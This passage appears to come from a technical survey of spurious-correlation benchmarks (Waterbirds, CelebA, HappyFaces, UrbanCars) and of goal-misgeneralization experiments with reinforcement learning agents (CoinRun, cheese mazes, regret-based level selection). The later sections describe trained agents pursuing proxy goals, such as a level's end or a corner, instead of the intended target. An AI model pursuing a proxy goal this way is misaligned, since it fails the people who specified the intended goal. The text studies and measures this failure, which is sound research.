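These figures are for early stopping. The text network, BERT, did not benefit from a stronger weight penalty. Sampling equally from all groups did not help on MultiNLI either, with a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, slightly below ERM's.

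The proxies in these datasets are weaker than the background in Waterbirds, and they work differently. In the CelebA training set, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, according to the group sizes in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025). Labeling every woman blond and every man not blond would be right only 55% of the time, while labeling everyone not blond would be right 85% of the time. Gender is useful only in combination with the picture of the hair. When the hair color is unclear, a classifier can lower its average loss by answering "not blond" for a man.

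The negation words are a stronger clue but a rare one. Based on the counts in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, about 76% of the training examples with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30% of those without one. But only 7% of the examples contain one, so a network has to classify most examples by other means. Neither dataset has a simple reference score like the background rule's 0%, and a low worst-group score is harder to attribute to the proxy alone. Blond men's hair may be harder to classify than blond women's for other reasons, such as its length, whereas in Waterbirds the experimenter can paste the same bird onto both backgrounds.

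The designer also cannot produce more of the rare cases. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men. For MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues pooled the public data and split it again, with 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing, so that the rare groups would be large enough to measure. The usual split puts about 90% in the training set. *UNMASK* (2026) evaluates on the standard MultiNLI development set, where the worst group has only 87 examples. Three methods tie at exactly 77.01% on that group because each got an average of 67 examples right. A single example counts for more than a percentage point, so small differences between methods mean little.

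When a correlation is found in existing data, it can also be unclear which attribute should define the groups. Sagawa and colleagues tested how much this matters on CelebA by withholding the gender labels from group DRO. They instead gave it a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and four irrelevant ones such as eyeglasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO had the right groups and 37.8% for ERM. Imprecise group labels can therefore still help, as long as one of the attributes is closely related to the real proxy.

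### Label errors and shifts inside a group

Building a dataset from parts can introduce errors. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) reports two problems in Waterbirds. Some of the background photographs already contained birds, so an image labeled "landbird" could also show a waterbird. Some landbird species were labeled "waterbird". Jo and colleagues name three: the western wood-pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark. All three names contain the letters "tern", and terns are on the list of seabirds, so a text search for "tern" probably caused the mistake.

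Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed the images with extra birds, corrected the labels and retrained ResNet-50. ERM then had a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, which they compare with the 60% published in 2019. But they did not retrain on the uncorrected images for this comparison, and ERM's score on Waterbirds varies with the training settings. *$A^2$* (2026), for instance, quotes 72.6% from earlier work with the same type of network. Some of the 21-point gain may therefore come from differences in training. On the corrected data, group DRO scored 89.3%, only 8.5 points above ERM, so label errors and stray birds may account for part of the much larger gap in the original results.

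Jo and colleagues also found that group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 90.6% on the original data and 94.1% with corrected labels. The second figure is almost 5 points higher than that of Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, although both teams used corrected data. The label errors affect whole species in both training and test data, so a network can improve its benchmark score by learning that meadowlarks count as waterbirds, even though this makes it worse at the intended task. The errors therefore do not set a strict upper limit on the score.

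A more general limitation is that group DRO assumes each group will look the same at test as in training. It prepares a classifier only for changes in how common the groups are. The assumption is a strong one for waterbirds on land, which have 56 training images. Jo and colleagues tested it by restricting this group to waterfowl in training and to seabirds at test, again with corrected labels. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 91.7%, about 2 points lower than without the shift. Three other methods that use group labels scored between 79.1% and 89.2%. A variant of group DRO that also guards against changes within each group scored 93.7%.

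The same kind of change reduced worst-group accuracy far more on CelebA. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on the original data, but 59.8% when none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses and all of those in the test set did. A high worst-group score therefore may not carry over to counterexamples that differ from those in the test set, even if they have the same combination of label and proxy.

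### Worst-group accuracy in recent work

With ResNet-50, results have barely changed since 2019. Jo and colleagues compared ten methods and report a worst-group accuracy of 62.6% for ERM on the original Waterbirds data. Methods that did not use group labels for the training images reached 83.8% to 89.0%, and methods that did reached 89.2% to 90.8%. Group DRO reached 90.6%, within a percentage point of its 2019 result. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports the same group DRO figures as Jo and colleagues for Waterbirds and CelebA, including the margins of error, so they are probably copied and not an independent confirmation.

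Better pretrained networks have changed the results more than new training methods have, though they do not remove the problem by themselves. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports results for linear classifiers trained with ERM on the features of CLIP, a family of models that learned from images and their captions. With a small CLIP model, average accuracy was 93.5% and worst-group accuracy was 7.9%, close to what the background rule would score. With a much larger one, they were 97.6% and 65.9%. A classifier using features from a small network still did poorly in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), correctly labeling 97.3% of landbirds on land but only 56.5% of waterbirds on land.

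The highest scores come from networks trained on unlabeled images. *$A^2$* lists a worst-group accuracy of 94.9% for the largest version of one such network, DINOv2, when given only the center of each image. That result is partly due to how the dataset was made, since the birds tend to be in the middle and a central crop removes much of the background. With a small DINOv2 model, the central crop gave 78.7% and random crops gave 32.4%. A method can therefore do well on Waterbirds by exploiting the birds' position, but it would lose this advantage on images where the object could be anywhere.

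## Removing every counterexample: perfectly confounded features and conflict tests

Giving more weight to the 240 counterexamples in Waterbirds during training moves the network toward using the bird rather than the background. If the experimenter deletes them, the background predicts the training labels as well as the bird does, so the two features are perfectly confounded and nothing in the labeled data favors either one. Test images in which the two features predict different labels can still show which one the network uses, but the experimenter has to specify which answer counts as right.

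### The HappyFaces benchmark

The company Aligned AI built a benchmark of this kind, HappyFaces, and described it in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each image shows a smiling or non-smiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. There are three sets of images:

- In the labeled set, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and the others always carry "SAD".
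- The unlabeled set contains all four combinations of face and word, with no information about which image belongs to which.
- The validation set contains the four combinations in equal numbers.

The task is to produce two classifiers, one that sorts the images by expression and one that sorts them by word. The labeled set fixes the answer for only two of the four combinations, so four different rules fit it perfectly:

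| Rule | Smiling, "HAPPY" | Smiling, "SAD" | Not smiling, "HAPPY" | Not smiling, "SAD" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the face | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Go by the word | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer 1 if either feature is happy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer 1 only if both are happy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unlabeled images include mixed combinations, so a method can search for rules that agree on the labeled images and differ on the mixed ones. But the unlabeled images don't indicate which of those rules the designer wants.

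Lee, Yao and Finn (2023), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose a method, DivDis, that uses unlabeled data in this way. It trains one network with several outputs, called heads, and each head $f_i$ is a classifier of its own. Training minimizes

$$\sum_i L_{\text{xent}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the labeled images. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabeled images, which is zero when the predictions are statistically independent. The third keeps a head from giving every unlabeled image the same label. Lee and colleagues penalize dependence rather than simply reward disagreement, because a head could disagree with another on every unlabeled image by using the same feature and giving the opposite answer.

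If the four combinations are equally common in the unlabeled set, the face rule and the word rule are the only two of the four rules that are independent of each other, so minimizing dependence leads to the right pair. This works less well when mixed images are rare. If only 10% of the unlabeled images are mixed, face and word agree in the other 90%, so even the correct pair of classifiers gets a high penalty. Aligned AI found that DivDis tended to work best when about half the images were mixed.

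HappyFaces measures how few mixed images a method needs. One of its two scores is the lowest share of mixed images at which both classifiers exceed 90% accuracy, and the other is the average performance for shares from 0% to 30%. Aligned AI reported 92.5% accuracy at a 10% share for its own method, which it had not yet published. The baseline accuracy is 75%, which a classifier gets on the validation set if it is right when face and word agree and guesses when they conflict.

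### The comparison with Waterbirds

One reader of the Aligned AI post commented that Waterbirds is a related dataset, differing mainly in that its correlation is strong but imperfect. The reader suggested that filtering Waterbirds to make the correlation perfect would give an equally challenging but more natural dataset. Lee and colleagues built such a version, called Waterbirds-CC. They kept only the landbirds on land and the waterbirds on water for training, and used the original validation images as the unlabeled set.

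Filtering removes only 5% of the training images, but it leaves two of the four groups empty, so group DRO has no counterexamples to weight more heavily. Training several networks in the hope that one uses the bird does not help much either. Lee and colleagues trained two networks independently and used a few labeled test-distribution images to choose the better one. The chosen network's worst-group accuracy was 36.0%, compared with 82.4% for DivDis with two heads. A network that used only the background would score 0%, so the independent networks used the bird to some extent, but neither came close to relying on it.

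Another reader objected that HappyFaces seemed less like a problem of generalizing to new situations than one of clustering. A program could sort the unlabeled images into four clusters, identify the two that also occur in the labeled set, and label the remaining two in both possible ways. This matters for copying the design for agents, because a method that uses the unlabeled set has already trained on mixed images before the test, whereas the agent in the coin game had seen the coin only at the end of the level. HappyFaces measures whether a method can find both features. To learn which feature ordinary training selects, the experimenter has to leave out the unlabeled set and train a single classifier.

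### Where the right answer comes from

Once DivDis has found several rules, someone still has to choose one. Lee and colleagues do this by asking for labels for the images on which the heads disagree most, and in their experiments a single label could be enough. They also show how to choose without new labels. In one task, each input joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and the two always match in training. A visualization showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph, so a person who knows that the task is about vehicles can pick the right head after looking at one training image.

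In both cases, whether the network has misgeneralized depends on the classifier's purpose, which a person has to supply. A network that relies on the word has misgeneralized if Aligned AI wanted to recognize emotions, but not if it wanted to read text, and the reverse is true of a network that relies on the face. The training data and the network's behavior could be identical under either purpose. More data of the same kind would not help. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) notes that two causal models can produce the same training distribution and still differ in which feature is stable.

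A method can also rely on the designer's knowledge without anyone noticing. In the discussion of HappyFaces, a reader asked how to stop participants from cropping the images so that one classifier trains on the face and the other on the text. Another reader answered that this would be cheating in a benchmark of general capabilities, but that a buyer of a safety product should want its engineers to use such knowledge. Experiments on goal misgeneralization need the same distinction. If an agent's observations leave out the proxy, the agent cannot follow it, so its success is no evidence that the training method would have prevented it from doing so.

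### Texture against shape

Some experiments have no right answer and measure only which feature determines the model's answer. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Texture and shape are confounded in ImageNet, though not by design, because photographed cats usually have both the outline and the fur of a cat. The researchers separated the two by style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface pattern of another, producing, for example, a cat with the skin of an elephant.

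They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images, covering 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. As sources they used only object and texture images that all four of their networks classified correctly. Human participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of the categories. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The measure was the share of shape decisions among all responses that matched either the shape or the texture:

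| Observer | Shape decisions |
|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

This measure ignores responses that match neither cue, and Geirhos and colleagues report that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks. A network can have a share of 22% whether it recognizes nearly every image or very few, so the experimenter also has to report the number of matching responses.

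The choice of source images is a capability control for texture, since every network recognized the textures on their own, but not for shape, since the object photographs contained both cues. On black silhouettes and line drawings, which remove most of the texture, the networks did much worse than people. The networks may have been unable to use shape, or these images may have been too unlike their training images.

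Geirhos and colleagues then trained a new ResNet-50 on ImageNet images after replacing each image's texture with the style of a randomly chosen painting. The share of shape decisions rose from 22% to 81%. The architecture can therefore learn to rely on shape, but this result, like the grayscale control for Colored MNIST, is evidence about a different network.

Later work disputes how much the test images favor texture. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) notes that texture fills an area while shape is mostly outlines. In one experiment, the backgrounds of the cue-conflict images were made white and the texture was gradually restored, and ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that the textures also carried color and pieces of shape, and that the participants' answer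 screen may have encouraged them to match shapes because it showed an icon for each category. A single percentage for cue preference therefore depends on the test images as well as the learner. Varying the strength of each cue would show whether the preference persists when neither cue has an obvious advantage.

### More than one shortcut

A test with one proxy can also mislead if the training data contain others. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study this. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image shows a car pasted onto an urban or country background, with an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside it. In training, the background and the object each match the car's class 95% of the time. The mismatches are independent, so both match in 90.25% of the images, only the object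 matches in 4.75%, only the background matches in 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

Li and colleagues report how far accuracy falls below the weighted average when one or both features are unusual. Subtracting these gaps from that average gives the accuracy in each case:

| Method | Average | Background unusual | Object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
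| Group DRO with background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO with object labels | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO with both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

When group DRO has labels only for the background, the network relies less on the background and more on the object. With labels only for the object, the reverse happens. An experimenter who tested only the labeled proxy would report a success in both cases. With both sets of labels, group DRO does far better on the images where both features are unusual. Its accuracy with an unusual background alone is slightly lower than ERM's, but its gap is smaller because its average accuracy also fell. Both accuracies and gaps are therefore worth reporting.

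Alavi explains the trade-off with a linear model in which each feature adds to or subtracts from the score for the correct class. Suppose the car contributes 2, the background 3 and the object 2. When only the background is wrong, the score is $2 - 3 + 2 = 1$, and the classifier is right. If training removes the object's influence, the object no longer offsets the background, so the score falls to $2 - 3 = -1$ and the classifier is wrong. When the background and object are both wrong, removing the object's influence raises the score from $-3$ to $-1$. In this model, suppressing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy in other groups.

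Alavi found the same pattern after adding a second shortcut, a watermark, to Waterbirds. Training on images with randomized backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. But accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%.

A test that changes one feature at a time can also miss redundant shortcuts. In another of Alavi's experiments, networks learned to tell cats from dogs in images with eight added shortcuts. Randomizing one shortcut rarely changed the predicted class, because the other seven still indicated the original class. A test that counted changed predictions therefore found no shortcut in three of five training runs. Measuring the change in the network's numerical score revealed all eight. An experimenter who moves only one of an agent's possible targets could miss its influence for the same reason.

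Proxies that nobody planned are even harder to deal with. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Overlaying a similar watermark on every validation image reduced ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. They also report that training against texture strengthened reliance on the watermark, with the gain on cartons growing from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so that difference amounts to three images and is much weaker evidence than the large changes in UrbanCars. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can lead models to exploit others, possibly unknown ones.

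### Choosing a training set and a test

The supervised designs differ in how well the proxy predicts the label in training and at test. The table combines these choices for a binary task with equally common classes. The percentages in the header are the scores of a rule that uses only the proxy. The percentage for the reversed test assumes Colored MNIST's setting, in which the proxy is right 10% of the time.

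| Proxy in training | Decorrelated test (50%) | Reversed test (10%) | Conflict test (0%) | Closest failure in an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts better than the intended feature | Colored MNIST with random colors | Colored MNIST as published | Only digits with the wrong color | Wrong training signal |
| Predicts slightly worse | Waterbirds as published | Waterbirds with 10% usual backgrounds | Only birds on unusual backgrounds | Goal misgeneralization despite rare counterexamples |
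| Predicts equally well | HappyFaces validation set | HappyFaces with 10% matching images | Only mixed faces and words | Goal misgeneralization without counterexamples |

The training set determines what kind of failure an experiment can show. In the top row, the labels favor the proxy, so all three cells resemble a reward that is higher for pursuing the proxy goal than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues propose scoring the unwanted behavior with the training reward, but this check can miss the problem if it uses only test levels. Classifying by color scores just 10% on the Colored MNIST test, which looks like misgeneralization, but in training it scores higher than classifying by digit. The experimenter should therefore also calculate the reward that an ideal pursuer of each goal would get on the training levels.

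In the other two rows, the training signal is correct, and all six cells can match goal misgeneralization. A proxy that is slightly worse than the intended goal is suitable for testing methods that try to make better use of rare counterexamples. An equally good proxy, as in the coin game and the colored spheres, is suitable for studying inductive bias.

As with the stars and moons, a conflict test can distinguish a classifier that follows the proxy from one that guesses, which a decorrelated test cannot do. But a conflict test cannot distinguish guessing from following each feature half the time. Reporting scores separately for matching and conflicting images distinguishes all three. A classifier that follows the proxy scores 100% on matching images and 0% on conflicting ones, one that guesses scores 50% on both, and one that alternates between the features scores 100% and 50%. The textbook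 *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends a related check that also works with many features, which is to score the same predictions against each feature's labels in turn. The score should be high for the feature the model learned and near chance for the others.

When both features predict perfectly, which one the network relies on depends largely on how easily it can learn each. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls this a feature's availability and finds that networks can prefer a more available feature even if it predicts less well. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), networks trained on simple shapes with several equally predictive features strongly preferred color. The preference can also change during training. After one pass through UrbanCars, the network's predictions matched the background 83% of the time and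 the object 61%, but after two passes both figures were close to 71%. In HappyFaces, the network may rely on the word simply because it is larger and plainer than the smile. An experimenter could check this by shrinking the text and training again.

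## Carrying the design over to a reinforcement learning environment

In an experiment with agents, the designer sets the strength of the spurious correlation by choosing how many training levels are counterexamples. The other parts of a supervised benchmark have counterparts too, but each match is loose in some way:

| Supervised benchmark | Experiment with agents | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
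| Example | Level | An agent makes many decisions in one level and may pursue both goals in turn |
| Label | Reward function | The reward depends on what the agent did and does not reveal what it should have done |
| Group | Class of level | There are usually two classes instead of four, with an approximate boundary |
| Correlation strength | Share of counterexample levels | Following the proxy costs more in some levels than in others |
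| Balanced test set | Levels with the target moved at random | An agent that ignores the target still reaches it sometimes |

### Where the matches are loose

A classifier gives one answer per image, but an agent in a maze can visit the corner first and the cheese afterwards. If each step reduces the value of a later reward by 0.1%, a typical setting, a 20-step detour lowers the return by only about 2%. The designer can make the choice final by ending the episode as soon as the agent reaches either target.

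A classifier receives the correct label for a counterexample whatever it predicted, but an agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level receives zero reward, the same as if it had died at the first obstacle. That reward does not indicate that the coin was worth anything. A counterexample level therefore favors the intended goal only if the agent sometimes reaches the target there, by exploring or by accident.

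Waterbirds has four groups because either type of bird can appear on either background. A navigation task has no such pair of labels, so its levels fall into two classes: those where the intended goal and the proxy agree, and counterexamples, where they conflict. The share of counterexample levels is also less informative than the corresponding percentage in Waterbirds. A classifier that uses only the background gets every counterexample image wrong, whereas an agent that follows the proxy may lose nearly all of its return in one counterexample level and very little in another. The designer therefore needs to know the average loss in these levels as well as their share.

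A classifier that uses only the background scores exactly 50% on the balanced Waterbirds test. When a coin is placed at random, an agent that ignores the coin will still collect it if its route passes through it. The experimenter has to measure how often this happens, for instance by making the coin invisible.

### The coin game and the 2% result

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced *CoinRun*, the game used in the best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization. The character starts at the far left of a level and the coin lies at the far right. The character dies if it touches an obstacle, and the coin is the only source of reward. A program builds each level from a number called a seed, so experimenters have an almost unlimited supply. The game was designed to be simple enough for existing algorithms to learn to play almost perfectly, which makes it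 suitable for studying goals because an incompetent agent's behavior does not show which goal it is pursuing. But the coin was at the far right in new levels too, so testing on them could not show whether an agent had learned to reach the coin or the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a later version of the game, normally with 100,000 levels and 200 million steps. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the episode. The agents that ignored the moved coin may have learned to reach the end of the level, but they may instead have learned to head for the tall wall beside the coin, which would have worked equally well in training.

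The researchers then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a varying share of levels. When just 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin, agents ran past the coin at test much less often, and larger shares helped further. If these runs also used 100,000 levels, 2% amounts to 2,000 counterexamples, compared with 240 in Waterbirds. The two results are not on the same scale, but they show why a percentage alone is a poor measure of how much evidence the learner had.

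To check that the agents remained competent, Langosco and colleagues also counted how often the agents died or got stuck on training levels, where the coin was usually at the end. This count shows that an agent could get through a level, but it is weaker evidence that the agent could reach a coin elsewhere. A stricter capability control would use the test levels and either tell the agent where to go or train it further until it reached the moved coins.

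The sweep also changes the kind of generalization being tested. An agent trained without random coins meets a new kind of level at test, while an agent trained with random coins in 2% of levels has already seen that kind, just as the Waterbirds network has trained on a few waterbirds on land.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report that an agent built by Aligned AI, the company behind HappyFaces, solves the CoinRun problem. They attribute the original failure to training data that fit more than one goal, so that the AI picks the simplest. To judge this claim, as with HappyFaces, readers need to know whether the method had access to levels with the coin in other places and which assumptions its designers built in.

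### Moving the target only a little

In the coin sweep, the few random coins could be anywhere in the level. Langosco and colleagues varied the goal's position differently in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. They first trained agents with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was in random places, these agents ignored it and went to the corner. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and widened that region from size 1 to size 16.

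The agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because the cheese was no longer reliably in the exact corner. The agents probably learned a broader proxy instead. An agent can head for the upper right and look for the cheese only when it gets close, with little or no loss in training performance.

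Abdel Sadek and colleagues combined the two kinds of variation in a maze they designed. The cheese was in the corner in most training levels and somewhere within a square region around the corner in the rest. Agents trained in the standard way did poorly on fully random mazes, whatever the size of the region. Similarly, in CelebA, having blond men without glasses in the training data did not prepare a classifier for blond men with glasses. A report on an agent experiment should therefore give both the share of counterexample levels and the range of target positions in them.

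Moving several things at once also makes failures hard to interpret. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses a small gridworld in which, during training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava is always in the same place. Its test levels move the goal to a random position and vary the lava's position. An agent that fails there may be heading for the old corner, or it may have learned one safe path and be unable to avoid lava elsewhere. Moving the goal and the lava in separate tests would distinguish these explanations.

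### Color against shape in a maze

Location is the proxy in both the coin game and the cheese maze. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze in which location did not predict where the target was. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. At test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could match either the color or the shape of its training target. It occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there.

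This is the agent counterpart of the image of a cat with elephant skin. The behavior counts as misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines. With 102 trials, the standard error of the 89% is about 3 percentage points, which measures the uncertainty in our estimate of the trained agent's preference. A claim about the training method also requires repeating the training with many random seeds.

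The preference may also depend on the particular objects. Shah and colleagues point out that researchers designed many of the known examples to show goal misgeneralization, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens. They suggest varying many of the features that are fixed in training and counting how many lead to goal misgeneralization.

Brown and Young (2026) ran a larger experiment of this kind in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object such as a red cross. The twelve possible targets combined three colors and four shapes. They then tested the agents in new mazes that each contained two objects. Adding one color and two shapes gave 276 possible pairs. For each agent and pair, they ran 100 episodes and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither. Counting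 the episodes in which it reached neither keeps a failure to navigate from being mistaken for a preference.

In these mazes, shape guided the agents' choices more than color did. The cross was the most influential feature and black the least. Langosco and colleagues found that color mattered more, but the experiments used different colors, shapes, mazes and rewards, so both results could be right. Together, they don't support a general rule that such agents prefer either color or shape.

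Brown and Young also checked whether the choices were consistent. For each agent, they fitted a score for every object using some of the pairs, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the other pairs. The predictions were right for about 90% of pairs, although each training maze had contained only one target and the reward had never required the agents to rank objects.

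Some of their other agents trained with a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward. Distractors give the designer a way to create counterexamples that isn't available with images of single birds. If a level contains a red cross that earns reward and a red ring that doesn't, color no longer identifies the target, and the agent has to use shape. The designer can break a correlation inside each level this way without moving anything to an unusual place.

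The order of training can matter too. In agents trained on one target and then another, preferences from the first stage persisted, even for features that the second target lacked. If the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order could change the final preferences significantly. Mixing counterexample levels throughout training can therefore produce different results from adding the same number at the end.

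### When a proxy policy is good enough for training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a formal version of this design. Let $R$ be the reward function for the intended goal and $\tilde{R}$ the one for the proxy goal, and let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ under $R$. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal:

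$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \;\subseteq\; \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Training on such a level never gives the agent a reason to stop pursuing the proxy optimally. A level is distinguishing, for a constant $C \geq 0$, if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return for the intended goal. Other policies that are optimal for the proxy may still achieve that best return, for example by passing the cheese on the way to the corner.

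In the formal setting, distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the training distribution and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment distribution, which is the test distribution in an experiment. $\alpha$ is 0 in the original coin demonstration, and the sweep raises it to 0.02 and beyond.

In the theorem, a solution is any policy whose average training return is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, then in deployment some solution is optimal for the proxy goal but falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return for the intended goal.

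The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy on every level. On non-distinguishing levels, it gets the same return as the best policy. On distinguishing levels, its return is lower than the best policy's by more than $C$ but at most 1. Its average training return is therefore at most $\alpha$ below the best, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of the levels, so its average loss is greater than $\beta C$.

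With 2% distinguishing levels, then, a policy that purely pursues the proxy is at most 0.02 below the optimum in training. Suppose the best policy averages 0.95 on both classes of level, while the proxy policy averages 0.95 where the goals agree and 0.10 where they don't. Their training averages are 0.95 and

$$0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.933,$$

a difference of 0.017. On a test that consists only of distinguishing levels, the averages are 0.95 and 0.10.

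The same arithmetic gives the share of counterexamples needed to rule this policy out. If the policy loses $L$ on the average distinguishing level, its training shortfall is $\alpha L$, so it stops being a solution once $\alpha$ exceeds $\varepsilon / L$. With the example's loss of 0.85 and a tolerance of 0.01, a share of about 1.2% is enough. That share rules out only the pure proxy policy. An agent that follows the proxy in only some distinguishing levels has a smaller shortfall and may still be within the tolerance.

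In Waterbirds, the 5% share of counterexamples corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 0.05, with accuracy in place of return. The theorem's reasoning fits the network that trained for only one pass. That network's average test accuracy was 93.8%, lower than the 95% that a rule using only the background would get, so the rule's 5-point shortfall was well within the network's tolerance. The reasoning does not explain the fully trained network, which made no training errors and had presumably memorized the counterexamples. Agents have less opportunity to memorize counterexamples when a program generates new levels throughout training.

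When no training level distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy, a policy that pursues the proxy can be exactly optimal, and better optimization does not help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this kind of situation goal-environment ambiguity.

### Selecting levels by regret

On Waterbirds, group DRO gave the rare images more weight by minimizing the loss of the worst group. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a related approach for agents that does not require anyone to sort the levels into classes. It uses regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets:

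$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

An imagined adversary chooses the distribution of levels $\Lambda$ on which the agent's average regret is highest, and training looks for the policy with the lowest regret under that choice:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{\Lambda} \; G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

If the agent follows the proxy policy and ignores the cheese, the adversary can choose levels with the cheese away from the corner, where the agent loses far more than $\alpha$. A second theorem shows that any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every deployment distribution. This holds because an agent that sees the whole level could in principle act optimally on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If the agent sees only part of the level, there may be no policy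 that acts optimally on every level, and the guarantee becomes weaker.

Selecting levels by regret avoids favoring mazes that no agent can solve. The best possible return varies between mazes, and in some of them walls block every route to the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead selected the levels with the lowest return, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the selected levels for most training mixtures in the corner task, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even on ordinary levels, because agents can't learn anything from an unsolvable maze. This problem hardly arises with clean image labels. In Waterbirds, a perfect classifier has almost no loss in any group, so high loss and high regret coincide.

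The experiments compare regret-based selection with domain randomization, the standard practice of drawing training levels from a fixed distribution. "Domain" here is part of the method's name and does not imply several training distributions. The researchers tested two regret-based methods:

- Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a store of levels. It alternates between sampling new levels, which enter the store if the agent's estimated regret on them is high enough, and training the agent on levels from the store.
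- ACCEL also makes small changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and estimates the agent's regret on the results.

Each method ran with two estimates of regret. One used the highest return the agent had achieved on the level as the best possible return. The other calculated the best possible return exactly, for example from the shortest path through the maze, though this calculation would rarely be possible in practice.

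In the first task, a mouse looks for cheese in a 13-by-13 maze, and the proxy is the top left corner. In the second, the proxy is a dish. The cheese is on the dish in ordinary levels and usually somewhere else in counterexample levels. The episode ends when the mouse reaches either the cheese or the dish. The share of counterexample levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% included for comparison.

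Under domain randomization, agents in the corner task pursued the corner until the share of counterexample levels reached about 10%. In the dish task, they pursued the cheese once the share reached about 1%. All the regret-based methods produced the intended behavior in the corner task at 1%, and some did at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret worked at every positive share tested, even when only one level in 100,000 was a counterexample. But in a third task, with keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it had to estimate the best return from experience.

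Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored the agents by the proxy goal. In the corner and dish tasks, agents that missed the cheese in counterexample levels often reached the corner or the dish instead. They also did well on ordinary levels, which rules out a general loss of navigation skill. The agents trained only on counterexample levels show what return was achievable, much as the network trained on gray digits showed that the digits were readable.

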